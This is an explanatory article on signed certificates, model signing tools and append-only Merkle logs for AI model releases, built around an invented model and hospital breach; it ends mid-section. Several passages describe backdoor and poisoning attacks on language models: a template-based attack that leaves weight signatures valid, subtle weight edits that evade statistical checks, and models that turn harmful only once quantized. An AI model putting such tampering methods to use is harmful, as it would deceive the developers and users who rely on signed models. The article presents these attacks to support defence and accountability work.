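# Signed certificates and tamper-evident audit trails for AI model releases

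## What has to be proved when an AI model is released?

A release certificate for an AI model is a signed statement that a named model met stated conditions before its developer let people use it. The certificate should be backed by an audit trail, a dated record of the tests, approvals and changes that led to the release. A trail is tamper-evident if nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a detectable mark. The underlying techniques are old by computing standards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for electronic signatures, lists funds transfer and software distribution among the uses of such signatures. Applying these techniques to model release decisions is newer, and most complete schemes for doing so have been proposed but not implemented.

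The demand for proof comes from people who have to rely on a model but can't look inside the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes users, insurers, investors and policymakers among them. It also notes that the standard of reasonable care for deploying the most capable AI systems is unsettled, so a court may later judge a decision negligent even if it looked fine when it was made. Independent evidence from the time of the decision helps whoever has to defend it.

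### An invented release

Suppose a developer trains a large language model, M. At intervals it saves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how M behaves. Each saved set is called a checkpoint. On 2 March the developer gives an outside assessor access to checkpoint 40. The assessor spends two weeks testing whether M helps with cyberattacks, using no filters and no system prompt (the instructions a service places before every user's message). On 20 March a release committee of five reads the developer's own results and a summary of the assessor's report, and approves the release on condition that a filter blocks requests for attack code. The service opens on 27 March with a system prompt and two filters. To save money, the developer runs the weights at a lower numerical precision than the assessor tested.

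In September an intruder uses M to break into a hospital's network. The hospital is a customer of the service, a regulator opens a file, and the matter looks likely to reach court. Between them they will want to know:

- Are the files now running the same files that the assessor tested?
- Who approved the release?
- When did they approve it, before the launch or after the complaint?
- What evidence did they have in front of them?
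- Did anybody leave something out, such as a failed test?
- Was the evidence true?

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. The bank's investigators need to know which model version was live that day, which prompt templates and approvals applied, and whether there were any emergency fixes. According to the paper, such questions often go unanswered, and in many current deployments the details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

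### Digests, signatures and keys

The developer can check whether two sets of files are the same by comparing their digests. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from a file of any size. NIST requires of the hash functions it approves that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. Changing even one of M's billions of weights will almost certainly change the digest. So if the assessor records the digest of checkpoint 40 in March, anyone who has the files in September can recompute the digest and compare. A customer who only uses M over the internet can't do this, because they don't have the files.

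A digest doesn't show who produced it, so the developer writes a statement containing the digest and adds a digital signature. The developer signs with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone can have the mathematically linked public key, which can check signatures but not make them. In most of the schemes that NIST approves, the signing software hashes the statement and combines the result with the private key to make the signature. The person checking it hashes the statement again and runs the resulting digest, the signature and the public key through a procedure that either succeeds or fails. The check fails if even a comma in the statement has moved. Since only a holder of the private key could have made the signature, the recipient can also show it to a third party, such as a judge, as evidence that the developer signed, which NIST calls non-repudiation.

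A court may want to check a release record many years later, when its signature may no longer be secure. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 signature standard to withstand attacks from a large quantum computer. In August 2024, the US Secretary of Commerce approved two standards intended to resist such attacks, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page.

A digital signature does not by itself prove who signed. Anyone can generate a key pair and, in NIST's example, sign a message as the President of the United States. The usual remedy is an identity certificate. A trusted body called a certification authority checks the applicant's identity, then signs a statement that the public key belongs to that organisation. The authority should also confirm that the applicant holds the matching private key. Otherwise a dishonest applicant could attach its own name to somebody else's key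 and claim that party's signatures as its own.

### Two meanings of "certificate" and of "attestation"

Unlike a release certificate, which is about a model, an identity certificate is about a key. The hospital could therefore confirm that the developer's identity certificate is valid without learning anything about whether M was fit for release.

The release sense of "certificate" comes from product testing. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) follows the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 in defining certification as a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". On that strict definition, a developer that signs a statement about its own model has issued a declaration rather than a certificate, however elaborate the cryptography. People use "release certificate" for both, so readers should first check who signed.

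Certificates vary just as much in what they cover. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a scheme that would bundle model documentation, findings from people who tried to make the model misbehave, monitoring plans and legal declarations. Each authorisation would point to the digest of the whole bundle. The list in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) is narrower: the model's name, version and digest, its file format, any embedded code, malware scans, a summary of minimal tests, and the permissions the model needs to run. A certificate based on this list could be valid without containing any evidence about cyberattacks.

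"Attestation" has a human sense and a machine sense. In the human sense, a person or organisation decides that something meets stated requirements and issues a statement saying so. The committee's approval of M is an attestation of this kind. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) and Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduce two editions of the ISO vocabulary. Both editions include the caveat that the statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

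In the machine sense of attestation, a device produces evidence about its own state. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet specification, defines three central roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. When the attester is a processor that signs a report of the software and data loaded into it, the report is called a hardware attestation. Such a report could establish that a server loaded M's weights, but not whether the committee was right to approve them.

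### Commitments and the chain of custody

Sometimes a party needs to fix a statement now and reveal it later. For example, the assessor may want to show afterwards that it chose the pass mark for M before it saw any results, without telling the developer the mark in advance. It can add a long random number to the text stating the mark, hash the two together and publish the digest, which is called a commitment. To open the commitment, the assessor releases the text and the number, and anyone can recompute the digest. Without the random number, the developer could hash each of the few possible pass marks and see which one matched.

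*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a format for describing tests of AI agents, includes a plan to use commitments that would hide the expected answers from the developing team but still let the testing software check outputs against them. The current release produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit.

All of these tools help establish a chain of custody, an unbroken and checkable record that links the model tested to the model released and served. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) observes that current AI governance frameworks assume such a chain exists. For M, the assessor's report would have to include the digest of checkpoint 40, the committee's approval would have to cite both the report and the digest, and the deployment record would have to cite the approval. If any of these documents identifies the model only as "M", somebody could have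 substituted a different checkpoint.

### Five claims, and how far cryptography reaches

The questions about model M reduce to five claims: that the files and documents are unchanged (integrity), that a particular party signed them (origin), that the party signed them at a particular time (time), that nothing is missing (completeness), and that what the party signed is true (truth).

Cryptography protects integrity directly. If the committee's signed approval lists the digests of the reports it relied on, nobody can later substitute a more favorable report. This protection begins only at signing, so if an employee doctors a report beforehand, the doctored version gets a valid signature. Cryptography can establish origin nearly as well, but this depends more on office procedures. A valid signature shows that somebody used the committee's private key, but if the key is on a laptop that three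 engineers share, the signature does not show that the committee ever met.

The time of signing is hard to prove because the signer can write any date in the document. The developer could sign an approval in October and date it 20 March. Barker (2009), in guidance for NIST, makes this point and offers two remedies. A trusted timestamp authority can sign the document's digest together with the time on its own clock, which shows that the document existed by then. Alternatively, the party who will check the signature can supply data for the signer to include. If the assessor sends a fresh random number on 18 March and the signed approval contains it, the developer cannot have signed before 18 March. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing Barker's document because other standards bodies now have fuller guidance on time-stamping.

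Under Article 41 of the EU's electronic identification regulation, in the version the UK retained (*Legal effect of electronic time stamps*), a court presumes that a "qualified" time stamp, one that meets the regulation's stricter requirements, has the right date and time and that the data bound to it are intact. The court does not presume that the data are accurate, so a report with a qualified stamp can still be false.

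Cryptography is of limited use in proving that a record is complete. Suppose the developer ran twelve cyber tests on M and entered only ten in the record, all with valid signatures. A well-built log makes it hard to remove an entry unnoticed, but a test that nobody entered leaves no trace in it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, where an auditor who checks the log learns that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the wider difficulty of confirming that a company has surfaced every relevant system, training run and governance process. The remedies are mostly procedural. An assessor who can see how the developer allocated its computing power, and can interview staff, has some chance of noticing the two missing tests.

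Establishing whether a claim is true depends almost entirely on people, which is easy to miss because "verification" has two meanings. NIST uses it for the mathematical check of a signature, while Brundage and colleagues use it for confirming whether a specific claim is true. A press release could accurately call M's safety results "cryptographically verified" in NIST's sense even if the results were wrong.

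Claims about the result of a computation are a partial exception. A trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor) or a zero-knowledge proof (a proof of a claim about hidden data that reveals nothing else about the data) can support the claim that a given test program, run on weights with a given digest, produced a given score. People must still judge whether the test measured anything relevant to a hospital's network, and why the committee acted as it did. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. For example, the record can show that the committee had the assessor's report three days before the vote, but not that any member read it.

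Present methods still require quite a lot of trust in the developer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, and an auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### A checkpoint or a deployed system?

Even with all five claims settled, the hospital would still need to know what they applied to. The assessor tested checkpoint 40, but the intruder used a deployed system, which is the checkpoint together with its system prompt, filters, tools, routing and numerical precision.

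Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes that developers make after release into layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, for example by quantization (storing them at lower precision). System-layer changes alter prompts, filters, tools and the rules that route a request to one model or another. Behavior can also differ between surfaces, such as a company's chatbot and its programming interface, under one model name. In one of their examples, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. In another, the hosting company Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

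A digest of the checkpoint is poorly suited to this situation. If M's developer saves the lower-precision weights as new files, their digest will differ from the one in the assessor's report, even if the model behaves almost identically. But deleting the filter that the committee insisted on would not change the digest of the weights.

A model's name does not reliably identify it. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even careful documentation can leave it unclear which version was tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations ran on the final released version, yet some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible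 way to avoid understating a danger, but it is not a measurement of the released model.

A certificate therefore has to state which object it covers. Reading a certificate for the checkpoint as if it covered the service is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means judging a part and applying the result to the whole. In M's case, this could understate the service's safety, because the filters might make it safer than the bare model that the assessor tested, or overstate it, because a tool connected at launch might make it more dangerous.

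*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes wider coverage for public agencies that use AI to score applications. The agency would sign and publish a reference list with separate digests for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. A hardware attestation would then have to match that list. For M, the assessor could honestly sign a statement about checkpoint 40 without filters, but the committee would need one that names the weights as served, their precision, the system prompt and both filters.

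The two statements would also remain applicable for different lengths of time. The assessor's findings apply to checkpoint 40 for as long as the files exist, but the committee's statement stops describing the live service the first time an engineer edits the system prompt, which could happen on the afternoon of 27 March.

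## How is a model signed, and what does the signature prove?

A signature on checkpoint 40 has to cover many files. Suppose M's weights fill sixty of them. The same folder holds a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units that the model reads) and a chat template (which arranges instructions and messages in the layout that the model expects). OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing such a collection as a unit. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

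1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the whole manifest once.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check the signature in a small separate file, which the developer publishes beside the model.
5. Whoever downloads the model runs the tool again. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the digest of each file and compares it with the list.

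Suppose an intruder changes one byte in the twenty-third weight file. The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed. But the file's digest no longer matches its entry in the manifest, so the tool rejects the whole model, even though the other fifty-nine weight files are intact. If the intruder edits the manifest to list the new digest, the signature check fails. The intruder could also write a new manifest and sign it with a different key. This would fool only a verifier who accepts anyone's signature, so the tool requires the verifier to name the expected key or identity.

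The tool rejects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), it rejected a model after the configuration file was deleted.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that people could then mix files from different versions of a model. Someone could combine the weights of checkpoint 40 with the configuration file of checkpoint 12, and every signature would still be valid.

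A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people continue to edit afterwards. The paper's attack uses a template, so the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper describes this as rare on open model hubs.

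### Whose key?

OMS works with several kinds of key. The kind of key doesn't change the digests, but it determines whom the verifier has to trust and how much damage someone who steals the key can do.

The simplest option is a bare key pair, with the public key posted somewhere such as the developer's website. A verifier has to trust that this key belongs to the developer and that nobody else has the private key. Anyone who steals the private key can sign any file in the developer's name. A bare key has no expiry date and no authority that can cancel it, so after a theft the developer has to get every user to switch to a new one. Signatures made before the theft become doubtful too, because the thief can backdate a forgery.

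With an identity certificate, the verifier relies on a certification authority to confirm whose key it is, though the developer still has to guard the private key. If the key is stolen, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only verifiers who check for revocations. The thief can deceive everyone else until the certificate expires. A company can also sign its own certificate, but this is hardly better than a bare key with a name attached. The OMS tool can also use keys held in dedicated hardware, which makes them harder to copy.

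Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. An engineer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The service records the signing in a public append-only log. An automated training pipeline can sign in the same way under its own identity. A verifier specifies the account and login provider it expects, and the tool checks the certificate and the log entry. This check still works after the certificate has expired.

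The verifier now has to trust the login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority, the log and whoever controls the account. Although there is no long-lived key to steal, somebody who takes over the release engineer's GitHub account can sign a malicious version of M, and it will pass verification. The forged signing appears in the public log, so the developer has a chance of discovering it.

Sigstore makes the stronger claim that with such monitoring a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". I think that is true only if somebody notices the entry before anyone uses the model.

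Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the OMS tool, tells signers to watch the log for their own identity and says a program for doing so is still in development.

A public log also has practical drawbacks. One practitioner interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) doubted that the public Sigstore service could handle a large company's volume of signatures. Others wanted to sign and verify on networks with no internet connection, where they cannot reach the public log. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but outsiders can then watch for forged signings only if the company gives them access to the log.

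### Who signs models today?

Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the project's first stable release. The OMS specification followed on 25 June. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its catalogue of downloadable models, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

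The evidence for Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that the partners "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but it goes on to describe a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's account.

Adoption remained patchy in 2026. The tool's package listing for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, labels it alpha software, despite earlier talk of a stable release. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that automated build systems could upload models to the hub under their own identities, without a stored password. This helps Hugging Face identify uploaders, but it doesn't give downloaders a signature to check.

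*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers do sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat ships software that can automate this enforcement.

All of these examples involve models that people can download. A company that keeps its weights private could still publish their digest. Customers would have no files to compare with it, but it would commit the company to those weights. If M's developer had published the digest of checkpoint 40 in March, a court could tell if the developer handed over a different checkpoint in September, because its digest would not match.

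### From signed files to signed claims

The case for signing models rests largely on how they are distributed. Maruseac and colleagues note that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it, and that open hubs give no indication that an uploaded model is what its creators intended. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that open models therefore have a supply-chain problem like that of open-source software, and that attackers have already exploited parts of it. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or a developer might train a model with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on restricted or poisoned data.

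A signature on a model's files lets users detect if the files have been replaced. It doesn't reveal poisoned training data, because a developer who was unaware of the poisoning would sign the resulting model in good faith and the signature would be valid. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore want publishers to use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets as well as to sign their models.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), generalises this idea by distinguishing three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim describes who produced the model, by what process and from what inputs. A property claim describes the model itself, such as its score on a test. Each claim names the party making it, so readers can decide whether to trust that party, and can trust it less if the claim turns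 out to be false.

CoSAI also sets out three levels of maturity. At the lowest level, an organisation signs the model as an opaque set of files. At the middle level, it links the signatures of related models so readers can trace a model's ancestry. At the highest level, it signs structured information about how the model was built, how it performs and which rules it complies with, and software can use this information to accept or reject models automatically. For instance, the hospital could refuse any model without a signed cybersecurity result from an assessor on its approved list.

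The 2025 release of OMS belongs mainly at the lowest level. The format can hold extra fields, but Maruseac and colleagues wrote that support for them was still to come, and CoSAI lists signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the tool.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to accept. A valid signature could help M's developer show that somebody else altered a harmful copy, but if nobody altered it, the signature helps the hospital prove whose model it was.

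### Linking a descendant to its parent

Any deliberate change to the weights breaks the match with the original manifest. If the hospital fine-tunes an open model on its own records (trains it further on a small dataset), the result needs a new signature. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the derived model sign it, and that the new signature extend the record of its lineage. The hospital's statement would give the digests of the new model and its parent, and describe the process that produced one from the other. A reader could then check that the original developer had signed the parent, but would have to trust the hospital's claim that the new model came from it.

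*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record for quantized models. It would contain the digest and signature of the full-precision parent, the digest of the quantized file, the quantization method, and the digest of the program that performed the quantization. It would also list how much quantization changed the weights in each layer. A verifier could reject a model if the changes in some layer were unusually large, since this might be a sign of tampering. The proposal defines no equivalent record for fine-tuning.

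In the same scheme, a provider uses a long-lived root key to authorise the keys that sign individual models, and uses those keys to authorise the short-lived keys that sign a model's outputs. The provider can withdraw a stolen output key by removing it from a public list. Anyone who steals the root key can forge the entire chain, so Sharif wants providers to keep it in secure hardware and use it only with several people present.

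This is one person's proposal, not an internet standard. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, in March 2026 and submitted a second version on 26 August. No part of the IETF has adopted it. The IETF's notice on the March version says to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

There is also evidence that such a record would not be enough. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for running quantized models on personal computers. Two contained no model weights. None of the other 198 included enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization and know that it should produce the same bytes.

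None of them described the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the quantizing program. Some builds fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds slightly differently. That difference can change the scale the program picks for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores. Two honest people can quantize the same parent model and get different digests, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

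Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The published descriptions weren't enough to reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. Once the researchers supplied the arithmetic setting and, where necessary, the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced the weights in seven of the eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. In a separate test, one compiler setting made the results agree across both types of machine they used, with no measurable loss of quality. So the problem looks fixable for newly made files, provided that publishers also release the calibration data used in quantizing, which the researchers could not recreate.

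Liu and Tsai give good reason to doubt that a verifier can skip the exact rebuild and just check that the errors are small, as Sharif proposes. They altered a small model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", while keeping every edit too small for their statistical tests to detect. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and an exact rebuild would have exposed it.

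But even an exact rebuild is reassuring only if the parent model is sound. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. An honest quantizer would then produce the harmful version, and anyone who repeated the work would get the same file.

### Validly signed and malicious

In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, installed updates that contained malicious code. Signature checks could not have protected them, because the updates carried the company's valid signature.

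CoSAI mentions SolarWinds as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys. But an attacker who gets malicious code into the product before the company signs it doesn't need the key, because the company will sign the code along with the product. For a model, the equivalent would be an intruder or employee who alters M's weights after training and before signing.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. If somebody alters the weights in between, the two manifests will differ. NVIDIA describes signing its models just before publication, and a signature made then can't reveal earlier changes. An early signature wouldn't help if an intruder had tampered with the training run itself, because both manifests would list the same compromised weights.

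## How does an append-only log expose later changes to the record?

Suppose the developer keeps a log of M's release, with eight entries:

- A: the digest of checkpoint 40
- B: the terms of the assessor's access
- C: the developer's own cyber results
- D: a repeat test, which M failed
- E: the assessor's report
- F: the committee's approval on 20 March
- G: the installation of the filter
- H: the launch on 27 March

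In September, after the attack on the hospital, someone at the developer wants to change entry D to show that M passed. Signatures on individual entries won't prevent this, because the developer holds the key and can sign a new version of D.

A simple defence is a hash chain, which links every entry to the one before. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. The logging software hashes A to get the digest h₁, then hashes h₁ together with B to get h₂, h₂ together with C to get h₃, and so on up to h₈. If somebody changes D, the stored digests from h₄ onward no longer match those recomputed from the log.

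But the developer can recompute h₄ to h₈ in well under a second, producing a valid chain with a false entry in it. A hash chain is tamper-evident only if somebody else has a copy of its latest value. If the assessor wrote down h₈ on 27 March, the rewritten chain will end in a different value and the assessor can prove it. If the assessor has only h₆, from 20 March, the developer can still rewrite G and H undetected.

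Chains are also awkward as evidence, because to show a court that F belongs to the chain ending in h₈, the developer has to hand over every later entry as well. In a log of a million entries, that could be most of the log.

### The same entries in a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree solves this second problem by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting digests in pairs, and so on until only one digest, called the root, is left. The root depends on every entry.

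```
               root
            /        \
        ABCD          EFGH
       /    \        /    \
     AB      CD    EF      GH
    /  \    /  \  /  \    /  \
   A    B  C   D  E   F  G    H
```

In the diagram, EF stands for the digest of the digests of E and F, and the other combined labels follow the same pattern. Before hashing, logs usually put one marker byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.

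Suppose a court already has the root and wants to know whether the committee's approval, F, is in the log. The developer gives it F and three digests: those of E, GH and ABCD. This is an inclusion proof, and the court checks it as follows:

1. Hash F, then combine the result with the digest of E to get EF.
2. Combine EF with GH to get EFGH.
3. Combine ABCD with EFGH, and compare the result with the root.

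If they match, F is in the log. The court hasn't had to read any of the other seven entries. To fake the proof, the developer would have to break the hash function.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the assessor noted the root on 20 March, when the log had six entries and its root was the digest of ABCD and EF. A week later the log has eight entries and a new root, and the developer supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The assessor combines ABCD with EF, which should give the old root. The assessor then combines EF with GH, and ABCD with the result, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries can't have changed, because both calculations use the same ABCD and EF. If the developer had altered D, ABCD would be different, and no three digests would produce both roots.

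These proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so an inclusion proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest.

### Two histories for two readers

The log's operator publishes the root in a signed tree head, along with the number of entries and the time. Because of the signature, the operator cannot later deny that the log was in this state. Anyone can then act as a monitor by downloading every entry, recomputing the root to check it against the tree head, and looking for entries that shouldn't be there.

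None of this stops a dishonest operator from keeping two logs. M's developer could show the regulator a log in which M failed test D and show the hospital's lawyers one in which it passed. Each log would have signed tree heads and valid inclusion and consistency proofs. The two readers would discover the fraud only if they compared tree heads and found that the developer had signed different roots for the same number of entries. They are unlikely to do this if they don't know about each other.

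Independent parties called witnesses can compare tree heads on readers' behalf. Each witness remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only if the operator provides a valid consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any tree head without enough witness signatures. If they require signatures from two of three witnesses, any two conflicting tree heads they accept must share at least one witness. An honest witness would have refused to sign the second, so the developer would have to corrupt a witness as well as keep two logs.

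A witness needs few resources because it stores only one tree head per log. It never needs to see the entries, so an insurer or a university could witness M's log without access to anything confidential.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits with deploying Merkle logs "at internet scale". It addresses a weakness of web identity certificates. A certification authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can issue a certificate for a bank's website to a thief, and the bank may never find out.

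The original protocol was RFC 6962. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), set out its replacement, which works roughly like this:

1. The authority submits a certificate to a public log, usually just before issuing it.
2. The log's operator checks that the certificate comes from an authority the log accepts. It then returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
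3. The website presents the timestamp along with its certificate, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one.
4. The bank, or a monitor working for it, watches the logs for certificates in the bank's name that it never ordered. If it finds one, it can ask the authority to revoke it.

The IETF classes version 2.0 as experimental, so the practical experience comes mainly from version 1.

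Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the logs don't prevent or recognise bad certificates. A thief can use a bad certificate for up to twice the maximum merge delay before anyone can find it in a log. The researchers say that each log has to count as a trusted third party, because its operator can defeat the auditing altogether by showing different histories to different readers. They leave methods for comparing tree heads to further research. Meanwhile, browsers can ask for timestamps from several logs, which makes it harder for an authority to collude with one of them.

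The hospital also couldn't tell from a log of model releases that a test was missing, because it doesn't know how many tests M went through. By contrast, Certificate Transparency works partly because the bank knows which certificates it ordered and can spot one it didn't. M's developer can likewise spot signatures it didn't make if it watches Sigstore's public log for those made in its name.

### SCITT: receipts for any signed statement

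The IETF has generalised the design to cover statements about any product. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the result, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), and compare it to using a notary. They wrote it with software in mind, and their examples of statements include test results, release approvals and deployment records.

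An issuer, such as M's developer or assessor, signs a statement that names the issuer and the subject, then submits it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the published rules for what it accepts. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt.

A receipt is an inclusion proof signed by the service. The specification's sample receipt comes from a log of eight entries and contains three digests, like the proof for F. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and anyone with the service's public key can check both offline. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts.

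The service must also log its registration policy and every change to it. Otherwise, a developer that ran its own service could relax the rules for a week, register a defective approval, and then restore the rules. Auditors must be able to repeat the checks that applied when the service registered each statement.

SCITT requires that everyone with access to the log see the same sequence of statements, but leaves each service to ensure this. Receipts must contain an inclusion proof, while consistency proofs are optional. A receipt for F therefore shows that F is in some log that the service signed, but not that the regulator and the hospital are looking at the same log, so M's users would still want witnesses.

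The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF working group's document list, shows that the supporting specifications are less advanced. A specification of the service's programming interface is with the RFC editors, and a format for one type of receipt is due before the IETF's steering group on 17 December 2026. The page also lists 39 related drafts, many of them about AI agents. One covers tying released model weights to what is running on servers, and another covers registering a test's criteria before running it. The working group has not adopted these drafts, so a developer that wanted to log model releases this way would have a standard way to package the records but no standard for what they should contain.

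### An event that nobody entered

A witnessed log exposes changes to entries already in M's record. It also exposes entries made late and, if someone outside has a later tree head, a log that has been cut short. It cannot expose an event that nobody entered or an entry that was false from the start.

The log's proofs still verify if the developer logs only ten of its twelve cyber tests, so they don't reveal the omission. To help detect such gaps, *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a second record of the same activity from a different party. For M, this could be a cloud provider's record of the computing time the developer used for testing. This works less well if one company controls both records, because it can suppress the second as well.

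A log can also miss events when nobody is dishonest. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric, an experimental recorder for AI agents, in ten scenarios. It captured every expected call to a model and every expected tool call made through a common interface called MCP. But the records contained only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have left, because the software did not yet capture some categories of event.

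The developer can narrow the gap by having its servers load weights only if they get a receipt for an approval that names the digest of those weights. An unlogged approval is then useless, so the committee has a strong reason to log it. The rule can also cover earlier steps if an approval is valid only when it cites receipts for the assessor's report and for every test on an agreed list. Birkholz and colleagues similarly advise people who rely on such statements not to accept any that lack a receipt from a service they trust.

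This still leaves out any test that wasn't on the list. An engineer can run an extra test, dislike the result and tell nobody. The rule also applies only on servers that enforce it, so anyone who can load the weights on another machine can get around it.

### What a receipt promises

How much a deployment rule achieves also depends on whether the service adds the entry to the log before issuing the receipt. In Certificate Transparency, the signed timestamp is only a promise to add the entry later. SCITT instead requires the service to register a statement before it releases the receipt.

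A smaller gap exists between confirming a record and having it safely on disk. Operating systems normally hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to storage. If the logging software confirms the record during that time and the machine loses power before the write finishes, the caller has a receipt for a record that no longer exists.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype to measure what it costs to close this gap. The software decides whether an AI request complies with a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record had reached storage when the software issued it. Beshane didn't measure how often records get lost. He measured how much slower the system becomes if it waits for storage, on a single Apple M4 Pro computer with four worker threads:

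| What the software does before replying | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and logs nothing | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Logs and signs without waiting for storage | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waits until the data reach storage | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Waits for a full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage therefore made logging about 113 times slower. Adding threads didn't help, because the software writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. Throughput stayed near 243 requests per second, while the median delay rose from about 4 ms with one thread to 32 ms with eight.

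This hardly matters for a release log, though it would be a serious problem for a service that logged every user's request. M's log has eight entries from a month, and nobody on the committee would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A developer therefore has no good reason to issue release receipts before the records are in storage.

The guarantee still depends on the disk working as its manufacturer specifies, and it doesn't include keeping a copy elsewhere. Beshane also excludes cases where an operator restores an older version of the whole log, and says that detecting forked histories requires an outside witness.

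### An entry made late

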